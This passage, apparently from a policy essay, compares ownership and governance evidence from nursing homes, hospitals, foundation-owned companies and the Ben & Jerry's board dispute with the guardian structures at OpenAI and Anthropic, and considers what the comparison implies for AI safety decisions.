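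Market position explains the White House scores better than corporate form does. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for companies that build the most advanced models, took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the rest. Four of the six (Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta) are ordinary corporations. Inflection AI, a public benefit corporation, scored only 36.7%, but this is weak evidence about its legal form because Microsoft had hired most of its staff in early 2024.

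Following the same company over time removes some of these differences. Between the index's winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Meta rose from D to D+ and OpenAI fell from C+ to C, though neither changed its chief executive or who controlled it. The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause. Between 2024 and 2026, all four went from banning military uses of their models to seeking defence partnerships. Anthropic has a trust, OpenAI a foundation, Google DeepMind a corporate parent and Meta a controlling founder. Competition evidently pushed all four in the same direction, although a guardian may have slowed the retreat at some of them.

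### Nursing homes and hospitals

Researchers can isolate the effect of ownership more easily in industries with thousands of similar organisations that often change hands, such as American nursing homes. Private-equity firms have bought many of these homes. These firms buy companies, often with borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within several years.

*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Atul Gupta, Sabrina Howell and colleagues, 2024) examines how nursing home buyouts affected the survival of patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans. Homes took in healthier patients after a buyout, so a simple comparison of survival rates would have been misleading. The researchers therefore relied on people's tendency to choose a nearby home. Equally ill patients may end up in homes with different owners only because of where they live, so a difference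 in their survival rates probably comes from the homes.

The study found that private-equity ownership of nursing homes raised the death rate of short-stay patients by 11%. If 150 of every 1,000 such patients would have died anyway, that means 16 or 17 more deaths. The homes also employed fewer nurses and complied less well with care standards. An earlier version of the paper, from 2021, estimated a 10% increase and about 20,000 extra deaths over twelve years.

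The result applies most directly to patients who choose a home by distance. The comparison is also mainly between different kinds of for-profit owner, since about seven in ten American nursing homes were run for profit. New owners with stronger financial incentives seem to have changed how homes treated patients even where the legal form stayed the same.

Studies of hospitals that gave up nonprofit status found less harm. *Association Between Hospital Conversions to For-Profit Status and Clinical and Economic Outcomes* (Joynt, Orav and Jha, 2014) compared 237 American hospitals that converted with 631 similar ones that did not. Profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converted hospitals and 0.4 at the others. It found no significant difference between the two groups in how death rates or the measured quality of care changed, and the converted hospitals did not cut back on treating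 poorer patients.

Picone, Chou and Sloan (2002) studied earlier conversions in *Are For-Profit Hospital Conversions Harmful to Patients and to Medicare?* and reported that more patients died in the first year or two after a hospital became for-profit, while staffing fell and profits rose. The harm was much smaller after that. A study that averages over many years could miss a brief rise in deaths.

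One possible reason for the milder results is that many nonprofit hospitals already behaved much like businesses, so a new legal status changed little. OpenAI was in a similar position before its restructuring, because it already depended on commercial investors. The health studies suggest that what owners want, and how soon they want it, matters more than nonprofit status.

### Companies owned by foundations

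Many large Danish companies belong to foundations. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that these companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than companies with other owners. This may be partly because founders who leave their companies to foundations have already built unusually stable ones. But the pattern is also what we would expect if patient owners gave managers more time.

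An AI company also needs an owner who will give up profit to prevent harm, and foundation ownership does not guarantee one. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) examines the drug company Novo Nordisk, whose controlling foundation pays for medical research and humanitarian work, and the chocolate maker Hershey, whose controlling trust supports a school. Both owners need their company's profits to fund this work, so they mostly want what other investors want.

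The OpenAI Foundation also relies on the company's success to pay for its grants, although its mission may require it to give up some profit. The success of Danish foundations is good evidence that the OpenAI Foundation can be a stable owner, but weak evidence that it will put safety before the value of its stake.

Hershey's history also bears on the role of state attorneys general, who supervise the OpenAI Foundation. In 2002 the trustees announced a plan to sell control of the company. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) estimates that the news raised the share price by more than 25%. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court because he feared the sale would hurt the local community. The trustees abandoned the sale, and the shares fell by nearly 12%. An attorney general can therefore block a major decision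 by a charity, though possibly with voters in mind as well as the charity's purpose.

### Whether chief executives change companies

In *Managing with Style* (2003), Bertrand and Schoar tried to separate the influence of managers from that of their companies. They followed about 500 senior managers who had each worked for at least two large American companies. If a manager's first company borrowed unusually heavily while she was there, and her second company began to do the same when she arrived, she probably influenced the borrowing at both.

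Bertrand and Schoar found such patterns in borrowing, acquisitions and investment. Some managers also had consistently better results than others. Accounting for who the managers were explained about five percentage points more of the variation in companies' return on assets (profit as a share of what a company owns). That is a real improvement, but the company, the year and other factors already explained most of the variation.

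Managers do not move between companies at random. A board that wants to cut costs will hire someone known for cutting them. *Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) therefore looks at companies that lost a chief executive for reasons outside the board's control, such as death or illness. Company policies changed no more than usual after these departures, but they changed unusually often when the board had a choice about the departure. So boards may pick new leaders to make changes they already want.

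Chance can also make leaders look important. Suppose every chief executive serves for four years and a company's profits vary from year to year purely by luck. Four years are too few for good and bad luck to cancel out, so some executives will average higher profits than others. Differences between executives would appear to explain about a quarter of the variation in profits, even though none of them had any influence.

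Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, argued that much of the CEO effect found in earlier studies could be due to chance. Quigley and Graffin (2017) disputed his method in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger than Chance*. The size of the effect remains uncertain, and all these studies measure financial choices and results, which may be a poor guide to decisions about safety.

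AI companies have had almost no changes of leadership to study. Amodei, Zuckerberg and Musk have run their AI companies from the start, and OpenAI was without Altman for only five days. Meta's reversals on open weights all happened under Zuckerberg, so a company's policy can change without a new leader. Still, studies of hired managers probably understate the influence of founders such as Zuckerberg, whom shareholders cannot remove.

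### Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter argue that only OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's have ever combined profit-seeking investors with self-appointed people who can override those investors in favor of a sharply conflicting mission.

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and ran it to support progressive causes as well as to make a profit. By 1999 its shares had fallen nearly 50% from their peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought it. To complete the deal, Unilever accepted an unusual board, with nine of the eleven seats held by independent directors who chose their own successors and whom Unilever could not dismiss. The board was responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, while Unilever controlled money and operations and appointed the chief executive.

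For about 20 years the board and Unilever settled their disagreements in private. The board says its objections persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. If so, the independent directors saved the jobs there by using a power that ordinary investors would not have given them.

In 2021 the Ben & Jerry's board decided to stop sales in the territories Israel has occupied since 1967. Israeli law did not allow the local licensee, Avi Zinger, to refuse to sell there while selling in Israel. In July the company announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive added a promise to stay in Israel under a different arrangement, and the board publicly objected to that promise.

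The announcement led to boycotts of Unilever and several lawsuits. At least six American states, including New York, ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. New York's main fund held $111 million of its shares. In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the occupied territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors' attempt to end the sales had helped to make them permanent. Fried and Reiter call this harm to both investors and the guardians' own mission "double trouble".

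The board sued Unilever in 2022 and again in 2024. In December 2025 Unilever finished transferring its ice cream brands to a separate company, The Magnum Ice Cream Company, which limited independent directors to nine years. The limit forced out the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. The former directors then asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

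The damage to the mission is clearer than the harm to investors. Fried and Reiter note that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the boycott announcement. But Unilever also published disappointing results around then, and the headline of the article they cite attributes the fall to rising commodity prices. They also mention the resignation of Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, citing a Reuters article whose headline refers to a debacle involving the drug company GSK and to an activist investor. That investor had urged Jope to end the boycott, so the dispute may have contributed to his resignation, but it was one of several problems.

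In settling their first lawsuit, the directors also won a promise from Unilever to give $5 million to humanitarian and human rights groups and to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers. Fried and Reiter describe this as money the directors extracted for causes they favoured. The directors could reasonably have seen it as progress on their mission, although the two sides soon disagreed about whether Unilever had kept its promises. Fried discloses that he has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

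### Whether OpenAI and Anthropic carry the same risk

Fried and Reiter count the events at OpenAI in November 2023 as the second case of double trouble. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die. One director replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". Investors nearly lost everything. Altman returned anyway, and Murati and Sutskever, whom the paper counts among the most safety-minded people at OpenAI, later left and founded competitors.

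They believe the 2025 restructuring left this risk in place, because OpenAI's investors still cannot hold the foundation's directors to account. OpenAI's charter does let other shareholders remove up to a third of the company's directors in any 12 months, but only with two-thirds of the votes outside the foundation. When the restructuring took effect, Microsoft held 27% of the shares and the other shareholders outside the foundation held 47%. If each share carries one vote, removing a director required just over 49% of all votes, so those other shareholders could not have done it without Microsoft. The foundation could also have chosen who filled the empty seats.

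The best reply is that OpenAI's directors defeated their own mission in 2023 only if they made things worse by their own standards. Fried and Reiter accept that the directors may have had motives other than safety, and the directors' testimony suggests that their main aim was better oversight of Altman. They failed to remove him, but the next board set up the employee hotline and gave the safety committee the power to delay models, a power the committee has used twice. OpenAI may have ended up with better oversight of releases than before the crisis, even though the people who wanted it lost their jobs.

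The departures are also ambiguous evidence. OpenAI may have become less safe when Murati and Sutskever left, but both had supported Altman's return and did not leave until months later. OpenAI's valuation rose more than sixfold by early 2026, so the directors put investors' money at risk but caused no lasting loss to those who stayed.

The two companies also gave their guardians very different powers. Ben & Jerry's directors had no control over the company's money or staff, so Unilever could transfer the Israeli business to Zinger without their consent. OpenAI's foundation can block a sale of the company, and its safety committee can stop a release. These powers make OpenAI's guardians harder to bypass, but also let them do much more damage if their judgement is poor. Ben & Jerry's original directors could hardly have predicted that their successors would fight Unilever over Israel. OpenAI's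 directors also choose their own successors, and their instruction to ensure that AI "benefits all of humanity" is much vaguer than Ben & Jerry's list of causes.

In May 2026, Fried and Reiter thought the risk was much lower for Anthropic, because a large enough majority of shareholders could end its trust. They called this clause a "kill switch" and expected future companies with guardians to copy it. Since the listing in November, investors have been unable to end the trust without the founders, so they have lost the independent protection that the argument relied on. However, the founders' own shares give them a financial reason to restrain reckless trustees.

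Even before the listing, the trust had less power than its board majority suggested. Fried and Reiter report that some board decisions required either the agreement of a particular investor-appointed director or the votes of 61% of the directors, and the trust's four seats out of seven came to only 57%. If an important safety measure fell under that rule, the trust's directors might have needed another director's support to pass it, though they could have blocked other directors' proposals.

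A guardian that harms investors may still be good for society. Suppose a guardian's average intervention costs investors $10 billion and usually achieves nothing. If one intervention in 100 prevents a disaster that would cost $1 trillion, the guardian breaks even. An ice cream company's guardian has no comparable disaster to prevent. Fried and Reiter say they do not know whether OpenAI's guardians are good for society. They doubt that guardians at one or two companies would achieve much, since rivals would take up the projects those companies abandoned.

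So far there is more reason to worry that guardians at AI companies will do too little than too much, since none is publicly known to have insisted on any of the pauses of 2026. Fried and Reiter think another crisis at OpenAI is unlikely in the short run, because the directors are new, strong rivals have made it less useful for OpenAI to hold back alone, and engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. This may not last, since Ben & Jerry's was quiet for 20 years before conflict broke out.

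### What carries over to AI companies

The nursing-home study is the most relevant of the studies from other industries because it found harm where customers cannot easily judge the product. A frail patient cannot tell in advance whether a home has enough nurses. People outside an AI company are in a worse position, since they cannot see its safety tests and may be harmed by a model they never chose to use. If financial pressure makes nursing-home owners cut corners that patients cannot see, it could also make AI companies cut corners on safety tests.

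Private-equity owners also have different incentives from AI investors. They usually want to raise a nursing home's profits quickly and sell it, often while repaying large debts. Many investors in Anthropic and OpenAI are betting on distant profits, so they have less reason to save money on safety staff and more reason to fear falling behind a rival. The likely danger at an AI company is therefore a rushed release, which no study of nursing homes measured.

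Researchers could detect an 11% rise in deaths among nursing-home patients because many of them die anyway. Catastrophes from AI would be rare, so a company could become much more reckless for years without its record showing it.

AI companies also move much faster than the organisations in these studies. Hospital researchers could wait several years to see whether a conversion affected patients, and the dispute at Ben & Jerry's lasted more than four years. OpenAI released two versions of Astra 75 days apart in 2026. A Danish foundation can improve a company by gradually choosing better directors, but a trust that works this way may be too slow to affect the most important AI models.

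Employees and suppliers also have more power at AI companies. A nursing-home owner can usually replace staff who object to its plans, and Unilever could keep making ice cream without the cooperation of Ben & Jerry's board. Leading researchers and computing power are much harder to replace, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023, so a change in legal control probably matters less at an AI company than at a hospital.

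The shortage of comparable companies will be the hardest problem to solve. Joynt, Orav and Jha had 237 conversions to study, whereas among leading AI developers only OpenAI has gone from a capped-profit company under a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation. Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on their boards. If lawmakers applied such a rule to some companies before others, researchers could compare releases by companies that were subject to it with releases by those that were not yet. They would still need to know which models each company had held back, for how long and at whose insistence, which most companies do not publish.
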